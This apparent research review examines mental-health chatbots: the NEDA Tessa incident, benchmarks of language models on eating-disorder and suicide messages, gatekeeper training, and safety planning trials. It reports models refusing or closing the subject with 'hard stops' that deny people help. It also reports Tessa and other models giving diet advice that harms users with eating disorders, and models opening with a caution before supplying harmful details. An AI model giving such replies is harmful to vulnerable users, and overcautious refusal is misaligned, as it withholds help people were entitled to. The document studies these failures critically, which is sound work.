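- Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about the change, and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA thought it was still running the original closed system.
- Michiel Rauws, chief executive of Cass, says the company added a generative question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade, and that NEDA's contract covered this.
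- Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team built Tessa so that it couldn't leave its script. She was no longer involved in its development.

Thompson and Rauws could both be right, since a contract can allow upgrades without the client knowing what a particular upgrade does. Fitzsimmons-Craft apparently didn't know either. In an NPR story broadcast days before the scandal, she still said that Tessa could not "go off the rails." After reading Maxwell's transcript, she said in KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* that someone might have "turned on" a feature resembling ChatGPT.

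In The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Rauws said that some of Cass's chatbots were generative but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. In a later Journal article, *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), he confirmed that Tessa was.

NEDA had some warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organization, sent it screenshots of Tessa sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones, a habit that eating-disorder specialists try to break. Cass removed the text. Rauws says it was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it, so somebody else may have edited the script after the trial. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable reply from the generative feature, but Thompson says she doesn't know what he means. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen generated text months before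 Maxwell did, though it might not have recognized it as generated.

Thompson told the Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend and none had complained to NEDA. This claim is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

#### One bad message in a thousand

Cass judged that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the weekend were unhealthy. Many visitors were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, so the rate in ordinary use may have been lower. But the rate among Tessa's own messages may have been higher than Cass's figures suggest, because Cass was assessing its own product and the 25,000 include messages from users.

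One in a thousand is not far from Therabot's one correction per 2,000 user messages. The two counts use different standards, but the larger difference seems to have been in who caught the bad replies. Therabot's staff caught them. Rauws says Cass fixed flaws in under an hour when users pointed them out, so people with eating disorders had to find them first.

Regular review would have taken little time. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours reading more than 150,000 messages, and at that speed one person could have read the weekend's messages in about ten hours.

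### Four changes at once

| | When researchers tested Tessa | On NEDA's website in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Women aged 18 to 30 at high risk, without an eating disorder | Visitors to the site, including people with an eating disorder |
| Purpose | A prevention course of eight conversations | A resource for people who had lost the helpline |
| Software | Prewritten replies | Prewritten and generated replies |
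| Supervision | Researchers reviewed transcripts monthly | Cass fixed problems that users reported |

The trial didn't test any of these changes. It found that women at risk of an eating disorder worried somewhat less about their weight if they used Tessa than if they didn't. People who already have an eating disorder need treatment. The researchers had excluded these women from the trial and given them details of NEDA's helpline, which NEDA later closed.

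It is unclear whom NEDA meant Tessa for. The Journal says NEDA offered it to at-risk visitors but not to people who appeared to have an eating disorder. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft had told MDedge that it would be available to both groups. People with eating disorders were going to try Tessa once NEDA announced that the helpline was ending and mentioned that Tessa would come next.

Researchers would have had to compare Tessa with the helpline to show that it could take over, for example by measuring how many callers found treatment. Comparing Tessa with a waitlist doesn't test this. Fitzsimmons-Craft herself said that Tessa was not an open-ended listening ear "like maybe the helpline was."

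The old Tessa replied to users' own questions by saying it had no answer, but the generative feature answered them. This removed a limit that had kept the chatbot safe, and no woman in the trial had used the new feature. Rauws says that Cass restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers, but those sources contain plenty of ordinary weight-loss advice. Doctors told the Journal that Tessa's advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health but inappropriate for someone with anorexia.

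Switching the feature off would not have made the trial's result apply again. The old script had praised a user for planning not to eat, and the snack advice was also scripted, if Rauws is right. Such replies would have been more dangerous for people who were already ill than for people in a prevention course.

The case is weak evidence about whether language models can deliver a counseling protocol. The version that passed the trial didn't generate its own replies, and nobody tested the generative version before people used it. Nobody had intended a model to deliver Body Positive, either. The Therabot trial is more informative about what a generative chatbot can do for people at high risk of an eating disorder. Tessa is much stronger evidence that a product can keep its name and its reputation for being clinically tested after an upgrade has made the test irrelevant. This risk is greater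 for chatbots built on commercial language models, because the developer can change the model without the clinic or charity doing anything.

### Current models in conversations about eating disorders

Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) report in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that general-purpose chatbots now raise the same concern. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) used interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates to sort the risks into seven categories, including giving generalized health advice, encouraging disordered behavior and helping people hide symptoms.

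In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), including Fitzsimmons-Craft, used these categories to test three recent open-weight models. They gave the models 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum, either alone or with a short profile of the user, and had another model grade the replies. A score of 100% meant low risk in every category. With profiles, GLM-5.2 scored 82.8%, Gemma 4 79.5% and Qwen3.6 67.7%. Without profiles, scores were six to eight points lower and high-risk replies were about twice as common, even though the questions often contained jargon from eating-disorder communities.

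Scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the profile mentioned an eating disorder. This is encouraging for a service like NEDA's, which could tell the model in its instructions that any user may have one. The finding is less useful for general-purpose chatbots, since many people with eating disorders don't see themselves as ill or don't want to say so.

The models were also much less careful with heavier users. When the profile gave a high body mass index instead of a low one, scores were about 15 points lower for GLM and Gemma and 25 points lower for Qwen. Some extra caution with very thin users makes medical sense, but people of any size can have an eating disorder, and the questions were identical. The true scores may be somewhat worse than reported, because when Wang and colleagues checked the grading model against a clinician, it underestimated the risk in 18% of judgments and overestimated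 it in 7%.

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models from 2024. An eating-disorder clinician judged only 44.7% of 268 sampled replies safe. The researchers had drawn three-quarters of the sample from replies to risky prompts, so the figure doesn't describe everyday use. Some replies began with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist and then gave the advice anyway, much as Tessa had done.

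The clinician rated every outright refusal as safe, but refusing is a poor general solution because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it would deny people help with ordinary questions about food and treat normal concerns as illness. Their three models almost never refused. Staying in the conversation without helping the person restrict their eating is harder, but a human helpline volunteer would be expected to do it.

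Larger commercial models also have trouble with eating disorders. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice on high-risk conversations, had clinicians test six major models in multi-turn conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that all six did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, mainly because they missed indirect signs that users presented as fitness or discipline. GeekWire describes a model that praised a user for mentioning a clear sign of disordered eating. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

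### The helpline and Tessa since 2023

NEDA did not bring the helpline back in the months after the scandal. It still offered an online screening tool and a map of treatment providers, and Gizmodo reported when the helpline closed that people could still text a human volunteer at Crisis Text Line, a separate nonprofit. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content. The Journal reported that the chatbot was more likely to return than the human staff, but Tessa appears not to have been relaunched.

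The research has continued under more careful conditions. Trial listings on Syfrah and TrialX describe a project led by Fitzsimmons-Craft that adapts the team's prevention chatbot for at-risk teenagers. The project again excludes anyone who already has an eating disorder. Her university has also registered a trial of a chatbot for adults who do have an eating disorder, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*.

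Other developers have continued to use scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a rule-based chatbot with people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. Another rule-based chatbot, JEM, is in public use in Australia and Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users there over JEM's first six months.

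## Gatekeeper training: noticing suicide risk, asking about it and urging help

NEDA's managers said that helpline volunteers without crisis training could not safely handle suicidal callers. Gatekeeper courses aim to prepare such volunteers, along with teachers, coworkers and relatives, to talk with someone who may be suicidal. The courses' instructions are simple enough to paste into a chatbot's prompt, but most of the evidence for the courses is about the people who took them rather than the people they went on to help.

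### What QPR and ASIST teach

QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) training takes about an hour, online or in person, according to *QPR Gatekeeper Training* (2020), a review by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy. In one trial, the hour consisted of a lecture, a ten-minute video, booklets and referral cards, and time for questions. Trainees learn to notice possible warning signs, ask directly about suicide, including whether the person has a plan, urge the person to accept help, and connect them with someone who can provide it.

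ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training) is much longer. LivingWorks, which sells the course, describes it as a fourteen-hour workshop in its *Review of the Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training Program (ASIST)*. The workshop takes two days and includes role-play practice, and more than two million people have attended since 1983, according to *The experiences of ‘Suicide Prevention Champions’ in the UK National Health Service*.

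*Suicide Training in Counselor Preparation* (2019) describes three phases of an ASIST conversation. In the connecting phase, the helper explores the warning signs and asks directly about suicide. In the understanding phase, the helper listens to the person's reasons for dying and judges how dangerous the situation is. ASIST also teaches helpers to bring out the person's ambivalence, since someone who is talking about suicide usually has reasons for living too. In the assisting phase, the helper and the person agree on a safety plan. The helper can move back and forth between phases as needed.

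A QPR gatekeeper therefore mostly passes the person on, while an ASIST helper also tries to make the person safer during the conversation.

### Effects on the people who take the course

Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention*, pooled 43 studies with 21,720 participants. Trainees' intention to step in rose by 1.03 standard deviations right after the course and was still up by 0.78 at short-term follow-up. Their use of gatekeeper skills rose much less, by 0.33 in the short term and 0.22 in the long term.

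These figures compare trainees before and after the course, so they include any change that would have happened without it. In a randomized trial described in *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students*, social work students who took QPR gained more knowledge and confidence than students on a waiting list, but both groups improved on referral and other gatekeeper behavior.

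*Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 trials, all randomized. The table gives the training's effects compared with control groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome for the trainee | Right after the course | 1 to 5 months later | More than 5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about suicide | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Confidence in stepping in | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
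| Gatekeeper behavior | too few trials | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Trainees seem to forget much of what they learned while staying nearly as confident as before. The effect on behavior across all time points was 0.16 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.37), so the trials do not establish that training changes what people do.

Even the estimated effect on knowledge may be too high. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for trials that may have gone unpublished, the estimate fell from 0.72 to 0.13, with an interval of −0.40 to 0.66. That interval ends just below the original estimate, although they say it includes it and find this somewhat reassuring. The adjustment is unreliable when trials differ as much as these did, so the true effect could well lie between the two estimates.

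The results on behavior may be weak because most gatekeepers rarely get a chance to act. A teacher who meets no suicidal student in the three months after a course cannot use the training, however good it was.

#### Effects on students in trained schools

SEYLE, a large trial in European schools published in 2015, measured how QPR training for teachers and other staff affected students. One group of schools gave staff the training, while the control schools only put up posters about mental health in classrooms. The trial found no significant effect of QPR on suicide attempts. WSIPP estimates the program's effects on two student outcomes at −0.05 and −0.03, where a negative number means fewer problems. The second estimate has a 95% interval of about −0.36 to 0.30, so a useful benefit remains possible.

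The SEYLE analysis left out students who had ever attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts. This makes new cases easier to count, but it also removes the students a gatekeeper would most need to notice. QPR might help those students more, but the analysis could not detect such an effect.

For QPR to prevent an attempt, a staff member has to notice that a student is at risk, ask about it, and get an honest answer. The student then has to accept help, and the help has to work. A modest improvement in noticing could easily have little or no effect on attempts.

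Newer studies still mostly measure trainees. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* followed about 9,200 people through a Dutch course and found large gains in self-reported knowledge and confidence. *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* found in a noninferiority trial that an Australian course left trainees about as confident as online QPR did. Since nobody has shown that QPR reduces suicide attempts, matching it on confidence is weak evidence that the Australian course protects anyone.

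### What helped callers to crisis lines

The best evidence that training a helper benefits the suicidal person comes from ASIST. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 US crisis centers. The researchers randomized when each center would get the training, then compared calls to centers that already had it with calls to centers still waiting. The raters who listened in did not know which training a counselor had received, and the counselors did not know that anyone was rating them.

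By the end of calls with ASIST-trained counselors, callers were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, links these improvements to counselors keeping callers on the phone longer, exploring their reasons for living and ambivalence about dying, and talking about friends, relatives and others the callers could turn to.

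ASIST-trained counselors did not assess risk more fully than their colleagues. For example, they did not ask more often about past attempts or current plans. They also did not show more empathy or build more rapport. LivingWorks (2016) adds that asking about risk had no significant correlation with how callers felt at the end of the call. This reading credits the benefit to what is unique about LivingWorks' own course, so the company has an obvious interest in it.

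The randomization supports the claim that the training helped callers, but it does not show which of the counselors' actions helped, because callers also influence what counselors do. Someone who can name a reason for living may be easier to help, and someone who already feels a little better may be willing to stay on the line. The ratings cover only the call, so the trial can't show whether the training affected suicide attempts in the following weeks.

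LivingWorks reports that the training's effect did not fade over the two years of monitoring. Crisis counselors use these skills on every shift, which may be why they retain them and teachers do not.

#### How high the human standard is

Crisis lines often fall short of their protocols. Joiner and colleagues (2007) describe 1,431 monitored calls in which counselors did not ask 723 callers about suicide. Among the 474 callers who were asked or who brought up suicidal thoughts themselves, counselors did not ask about means in 46% of the calls.

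Results for callers are also mixed. All nine lifeline studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* report less suicidal distress after calls, but they measured it in very different ways. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a lifeline study in which the urgency of suicidal feelings fell in 16% of callers, stayed the same in 76% and apparently rose in 8%.

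Text conversations with human counselors are a closer comparison for a chatbot. The same paper cites only two known earlier studies of chat-based helplines, which found that the helplines made visitors feel less hopeless. So helpers can probably do some good by text alone, although high-quality evidence on helplines of any kind is sparse.

#### What this means for testing a model

In the ASIST trial, counselors trained in ASIST improved callers' state without assessing risk any better. A chatbot test that scores only risk assessment could therefore give full marks to a model that asks the listed questions but leaves out the part that seems to help. Developers testing how a chatbot handles suicide risk will probably start with risk assessment, because it is easy to score whether the model asked about a plan.

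Such a test should still score risk assessment. SPRC notes that Gould and colleagues themselves stress its importance and thought counselors too often skipped it. A counselor needs to know how close the danger is before deciding whether to call for emergency help, and that decision can save a life even if the caller feels no better by the end of the call.

### Which parts of the training a model needs

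Gatekeeper courses try to improve a trainee's knowledge, attitudes (such as believing that suicide is preventable) and self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to step in, as *Gatekeeper competencies for suicide prevention among Korean social work students* lists them. People often know that a friend is in trouble but are afraid of saying the wrong thing. Trainees role-play asking about suicide largely so that the question is easier to say aloud the next time.

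A language model needs little of this, because its training data contain the warning signs and the QPR steps, and it has no embarrassment to overcome. A model could answer the confidence questionnaire from a gatekeeper study, but there is no reason to think its answers would predict how it treats a suicidal user. The largest effects in the literature, such as the gain of 1.03 in intention, can't transfer, because they come from solving a human problem and have no direct counterpart in a model.

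Models can appear reluctant to discuss self-harm because developers train them to be cautious about it. They may give a hotline number and close the subject. McBain and colleagues, quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, call these replies "hard stops" and regard them as a possible missed opportunity. A model that ends the conversation has the same effect on a person who was about to say more as a nervous coworker who changes the subject. The coworker needs practice and encouragement, but the developer has to change the model's training or instructions and then check what it does.

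Unlike a trained person, a model doesn't lose its knowledge between conversations, so it needs no refresher course. But an update can suddenly change its behavior for every user, as happened to Tessa, so its behavior has to be checked again after each update.

The behaviors that the courses teach could transfer to a model. These are noticing a sign, asking directly, exploring reasons for living, and talking about who else could help. Exploring ambivalence is close to motivational interviewing, in which well-prompted models already score highly, so a model might be able to follow this part of ASIST. Even then, callers might not improve as they did with human counselors, because some of that improvement may come from knowing that another person stayed on the phone.

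### Tests of recognition and judgment

#### Judging other helpers' replies

An early test used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a questionnaire that researchers had long used with human counselors. It presents remarks by a suicidal client, each with two possible replies from a helper, and the test taker rates how appropriate each reply is. The score depends on how far these ratings are from an expert panel's.

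McBain and colleagues gave the inventory to three leading 2024 models. The weakest did about as well as untrained school staff had in earlier studies. The strongest did better than mental health professionals who had taken a course in suicide intervention. But all three models rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did.

Developers now commonly use models to grade other models' replies, and a grader this lenient will pass replies that an expert would reject. The inventory is also a limited test of helping, because recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one. These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

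#### The benchmark of 2,046 messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models write, using 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or none. About 60% showed no crisis, 380 expressed suicidal thoughts and 139 were about self-harm.

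Five models then answered each message three times, without seeing any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the team's psychologists, practitioners and members with lived experience helped write.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
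| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The rates for all messages look low partly because most messages showed no crisis. They also include only replies that got the lowest possible score in all three gradings. With a looser cutoff of 2.3 or below, 28% of Grok's replies to self-harm messages and 13% of Llama's were harmful or clearly poor.

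GPT-4o mini had the lowest average score but the second-lowest rate of harmful replies overall. It often answered people in crisis by apologizing, saying it could not provide the help they needed, and suggesting they see a professional. Under the graders' criteria, this is only partly appropriate. Among its replies to suicidal messages, 27% fell in the middle of the scale, more than for any other model. Developers would miss this failure if they looked only at harmful replies, but looking only at averages would lead them to rank Grok above Llama.

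One of the five models being tested also assigned the scores. It ranked itself last, so it didn't obviously favor itself. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% for two human experts. That is close enough to tell Grok from GPT-5 nano, but small differences between models mean little. In the self-harm column, each model wrote 417 replies, so GPT-4o mini's 2.88% is 12 replies and DeepSeek's 1.92% is 8.

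#### Indirect signals

Judging when ordinary distress or risky behavior becomes a crisis is now harder than recognizing an open statement of suicidal thoughts. When four human experts sorted a sample of 206 messages, their average agreement with one another was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.65. Most of the disagreement was about where a crisis begins.

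All five models had trouble with messages that hinted at danger. Saltz and Leibowicz cite feeling like a burden on others and feeling cut off from them as examples of such hints from clinical theory. In the benchmark, the worst replies tended to follow requests for information that someone might want for either a harmless or a dangerous reason. The models often answered with little or no attempt to find out why the user was asking. Some opened with a brief caution and then supplied harmful details, as also happened in the eating-disorder tests.

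Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues observe that models did this even though they could label such messages as signs of a crisis. Detecting risk and acting on it are therefore separate skills, so a model that scores well on detection may still reply unsafely.

When a sign is ambiguous, QPR teaches helpers to ask directly about suicide. The question can distinguish a student with an assignment from someone in danger, and it lets a person at risk know they can talk about the subject. The benchmark does not show how often models ask, because it gives each reply only one overall score. It also ends the conversation after one reply, so a model gets no credit for what it might have asked next.

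A better test would count how often a model asks directly about suicide in its first few replies, both when messages contain indirect signals and when similar messages have an innocent explanation. Human counselors would be a fair comparison, and the calls that Joiner and colleagues describe suggest that matching them would not be very hard. The test could then continue the conversation and score whether the model explores the person's reasons for living and who they could turn to.

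The five models are also small or fast versions, and none is newer than 2025. GPT-5 nano did much better than GPT-4o mini, which came out a year earlier, so larger and newer models may do better still. There is less reason to expect this for indirect signals, since missed hints were also the main reason that major commercial models did badly on eating disorders in mpathic's tests.

### Should chatbots be gatekeepers?

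Saltz and Leibowicz pass on the suggestion that chatbots could be "gatekeeper-equivalents" without recommending it.

The first argument for giving chatbots this training is that they hear about suicidal thoughts all the time, while human gatekeepers may wait months for a chance to use theirs. Saltz and Leibowicz cite estimates that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some avoid helplines because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. A chatbot may be the only place where such a person mentions suicide, and it may be the only one available in the middle of the night.

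Gatekeepers also don't have to predict who will attempt suicide, which even clinicians cannot do with any certainty. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Asking about suicide and urging help are useful well before anyone knows how great the danger is.

But a chatbot has much less information than a teacher or a sister. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most chatbots have no record of them unless the user mentions them. People around a suicidal person can notice that he has stopped coming to practice or sounds different on the phone. A chatbot has only the text of the conversation, and the user may have chosen it because it would not tell anybody. If it responds to every sad remark with a question about suicide,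 some users will stop making them.

A language model may also be less able to persuade someone to get help. People put less weight on care from a program, and they may not feel obliged to answer it honestly or to call a clinic because it asked. A human helper can also sit with someone, make the call with them and come back the next day. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that models' safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, which is when a hesitant user might finally speak openly.

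The comparison to gatekeepers also implies more evidence of benefit than exists. Gatekeeper training raises people's confidence, but it has not been shown to reduce suicide attempts, and the SEYLE trial found no significant effect from training school staff in QPR. So even a chatbot that perfectly copied a QPR gatekeeper might have no measurable effect.

A chatbot that talks to millions of people should at least notice signs of suicide risk, ask about them plainly and encourage the person to get help. But a chatbot that does only this and hurries to the referral may skip what would have helped most. In the ASIST trial, callers did better with counselors who kept them talking and helped them find reasons to live.

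## Safety plans, referral and handover to a person

A QPR gatekeeper's job ends when someone else takes over, and an ASIST helper leaves the person with a safety plan to use later, often alone. Much of the protection therefore has to come after the conversation. A chatbot can help someone write a safety plan and can recommend a crisis line, but few chatbots can arrange a handover, which requires a human who can act to take responsibility for the person.

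### How a safety plan works

In the Safety Planning Intervention, a clinician and a patient write down how the patient will get through the next suicidal crisis, when it will be hard to think clearly. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (2026) lists six steps:

1. Warning signs that a crisis is building, such as sleeping badly.
2. Distracting things the patient can do alone, such as writing in a journal.
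3. People and places that offer distraction.
4. Friends and relatives the patient can ask for help.
5. Professionals and services to contact.
6. A plan for putting dangerous things out of reach.

Some plans add the patient's reasons for living. The patient starts with what they can do alone and brings in other people if that isn't enough. The people in step 3 don't need to know about the crisis, but those in step 4 do.

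The clinician also explains that suicidal urges subside, so the patient needs a way to get through the worst of them. Barbara Stanley, a Columbia psychologist who helped develop the intervention, does not want clinicians to "just give patients a piece of paper," according to HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*.

Clinicians used to rely on no-suicide contracts, in which patients signed a promise not to kill themselves. Stanley objects that only the patient gives anything in such a contract. Patients told her the contracts mostly made the clinician or the institution feel better. In a 2017 study led by Craig Bryan, a plan similar to Stanley's was much more effective than a contract at reducing suicide attempts.

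### What the emergency-department study found

In the best-known study of safety planning, Stanley and colleagues (2018) followed 1,640 suicidal patients, nearly 90% of them men, for six months after a visit to one of nine emergency departments. One group made a safety plan and then got phone calls from project staff, the first within 72 hours of going home and at least two more at weekly intervals. The other group got usual care.

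Of the 1,186 patients in the safety-planning group, 36 (3.03%) engaged in suicidal behavior, compared with 24 of the 454 (5.29%) in usual care. The safety-planning group also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

The difference is 2.26 percentage points, or one case prevented for about every 44 people who got the intervention. This estimate is imprecise because only 60 patients had the outcome. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.33 to 0.95, which corresponds to one case prevented for every 29 to 400 people at the usual-care rate of 5.29%.

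The study was a cohort comparison, not a randomized trial, so the hospitals that offered the intervention may have differed from the others in their patients, staff or other care. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. The study also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls. A patient may have been safer because of the plan, because someone called three days later, or because the caller got them to an appointment.

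A trial registration, *Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents* (2025), cites several randomized trials as strong evidence that safety planning reduces suicidal behavior in adults, but says few adequately large trials have tested it in adolescents.

The US Veterans Health Administration now uses the intervention nationwide. In *National rollout of a brief suicide prevention program for veterans*, Dolan (2026) reports that clinicians offered it to 69.4% of 86,913 veterans with recent suicidal thoughts or behavior. Gabriela Khazanov, who led the research, stresses that her team did not measure how good the plans were or whether they prevented suicides.

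### Plans made without a clinician

Safety plans vary a great deal in how specific they are, even when clinicians help write them. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring* uses 266 plans from 61 outpatient clinics in New York State, in which trained raters scored each entry from 0 (blank) to 3 (highly specific). For the step on making the surroundings safer, 29% of entries scored 0, 37% scored 1, and only 10% scored 3. The paper cites earlier research in which more complete, personal and specific plans reduced risk more. This is plausible, although patients who are less desperate may also find it easier to write a specific plan.

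A chatbot would therefore not need to be very sophisticated to match the quality of written plans from routine care. In *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* (2023), Larkin and colleagues randomly assigned 47 emergency patients to make a plan with a clinician in person, with a clinician by video, or alone on a tablet. The tablet program presented questions in a chatbot-style interface, and patients typed their answers. A rater who did not know how each plan had been made found no significant difference in quality, and patients finished faster with the tablet.

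However, with about 16 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation, so the tablet plans could still be noticeably worse. The researchers also excluded patients too agitated to take part, and this report of the trial did not cover later suicidal behavior.

The adolescent project has similar early results. In pilot work, the plans that teenagers wrote alone on a website were about as good as plans adults had written with clinicians, and nearly half the teenagers used their plan in the following month. The registered trial will compare the website with general education about suicide and measure suicidal thoughts and behavior over three months.

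The tablet program was based on an earlier intervention, ED-SAFE. Patients in ED-SAFE filled in a paper safety plan by themselves in the emergency department. Over the next twelve months, counselors phoned them and a relative or friend they had chosen. Larkin and colleagues report that the total number of suicide attempts was 30% lower than with usual care. So patients can start a plan without a clinician and still benefit, at least when people keep calling them afterwards. The calls may account for much of that benefit. Hospitals found them hard to sustain without research funding, which is an argument for automating the planning and using the staff time for the calls.

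### Language models that score or write plans

Trained raters take a long time to score a safety plan by hand, so clinicians rarely get feedback. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring* tested whether GPT-4, Llama 3 and o3-mini, none of them a current model, could score the plans instead. It compared the models' scores with the raters' using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

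On the original four-point scale, average F1 scores ranged from 38 to 79, depending on the model and the step. After the researchers merged two of the levels, the best scores rose to between 77 and 92. Merging makes the task easier but loses detail. On the merged scale that worked best for coping strategies, for example, a vague entry counts the same as a fairly specific one.

The models scored only four parts of the plan. The clinics had removed names and phone numbers to protect patients' privacy, so the steps that connect the patient to companions, helpers and professionals had too little left to score. A model also can't assess from the written plan whether the clinician explained it well or whether the people named in it would answer the phone.

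Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, had GPT-4 conduct the conversation. Their prompt has five steps: calm the user, build trust, find the source of the crisis, work out a plan, and obtain a commitment. Twenty psychology professionals each held a session with the chatbot, gradually revealing a user's distress. On a questionnaire afterward, their overall satisfaction averaged 6 out of 7.

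This study surveyed the satisfaction of people who were not suicidal, so it cannot support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot can provide effective therapeutic intervention to large numbers of people with suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's last step is also questionable. It asks users to commit to their plan, to refrain from self-harm for now and to seek help if the thoughts return. Having a plan makes this better than a bare no-suicide contract, but users get even less in return for a promise to a program than they did for a promise to a clinician.

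### How large a trial would have to be

To show that a plan made with an AI prevents suicidal behavior, researchers need a comparison group and a lot of people, because even among emergency patients the outcome is rare. Suppose the AI works as well as the intervention in Stanley's study, and the control group gets usual care. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

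Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with suicidal behavior in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 3.03% and 5.29%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0294 + 0.0501) / 0.0226² ≈ 1,220

A noninferiority trial against clinicians would have to be larger. Suppose it has to show that the AI keeps at least half of the clinicians' effect, which sets the margin at 1.13 points. If the AI is in truth exactly as good as the clinicians, both groups have a rate of 3.03%, and with a one-sided error rate of 2.5% the calculation becomes

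n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.0303 × 0.9697 / 0.0113² ≈ 3,600

| Trial | People in total |
|---|---|
| Therabot against a waitlist | 210 |
| Limbic's app against a workbook | 540 |
| Mindsurf against a waitlist | 1,964 |
| AI safety planning against usual care (hypothetical) | 2,440 |
| AI safety planning against clinicians (hypothetical) | 7,200 |

The noninferiority trial would need more people than all 14 generative chatbot trials that Zhang pooled combined. It would also have to measure everyone's outcome after six months, whereas most chatbot trials end within two months.

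These figures are optimistic because they treat the human effect as exactly 2.26 points. For reteplase, the FDA started from a cautious estimate instead. The cautious end of Stanley's result is only about 0.25 points. Setting the margin at half of that, 0.125 points, would require a trial of nearly 300,000 people per group, which is too large to be practical.

Trials with ordinary chatbot users would also have to be bigger than trials with emergency patients. If 1% of the control group engaged in suicidal behavior and the AI reduced this by the same proportion, a comparison with usual care would need about 6,700 people per group.

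Trials could be smaller if they measured outcomes more common than suicide attempts, such as whether people used their plan, contacted someone named in it, or attended an appointment. These outcomes wouldn't prove that a plan prevents attempts, but a chatbot is unlikely to protect anyone if its users do none of these things.

### What a crisis service does beyond talking

Crisis line counselors may call back in the days after a conversation. In a warm handoff, they stay with the caller while introducing the next helper, so the caller doesn't have to start again with a stranger. If the danger is immediate, they sometimes send police or an ambulance during the conversation.

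For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. In an earlier study of people who also got follow-up calls, 80% said the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

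These figures are callers' own judgments, with no comparison group. Counselors asked 1,169 callers whether researchers could contact them, and 23% refused. People who resented the call were probably more likely to refuse. Still, the callers' judgments are favorable enough that refusals alone are unlikely to explain them.

Checking on people again is also worthwhile. In a 2007 study of US crisis lines, callers' intent to die fell during the call but did not keep falling in the weeks afterwards, and 43% had suicidal thoughts again.

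Human counselors can do some of this in writing too. In surveys of a US crisis chat service and of Crisis Text Line, nearly half of the suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end of the conversation.
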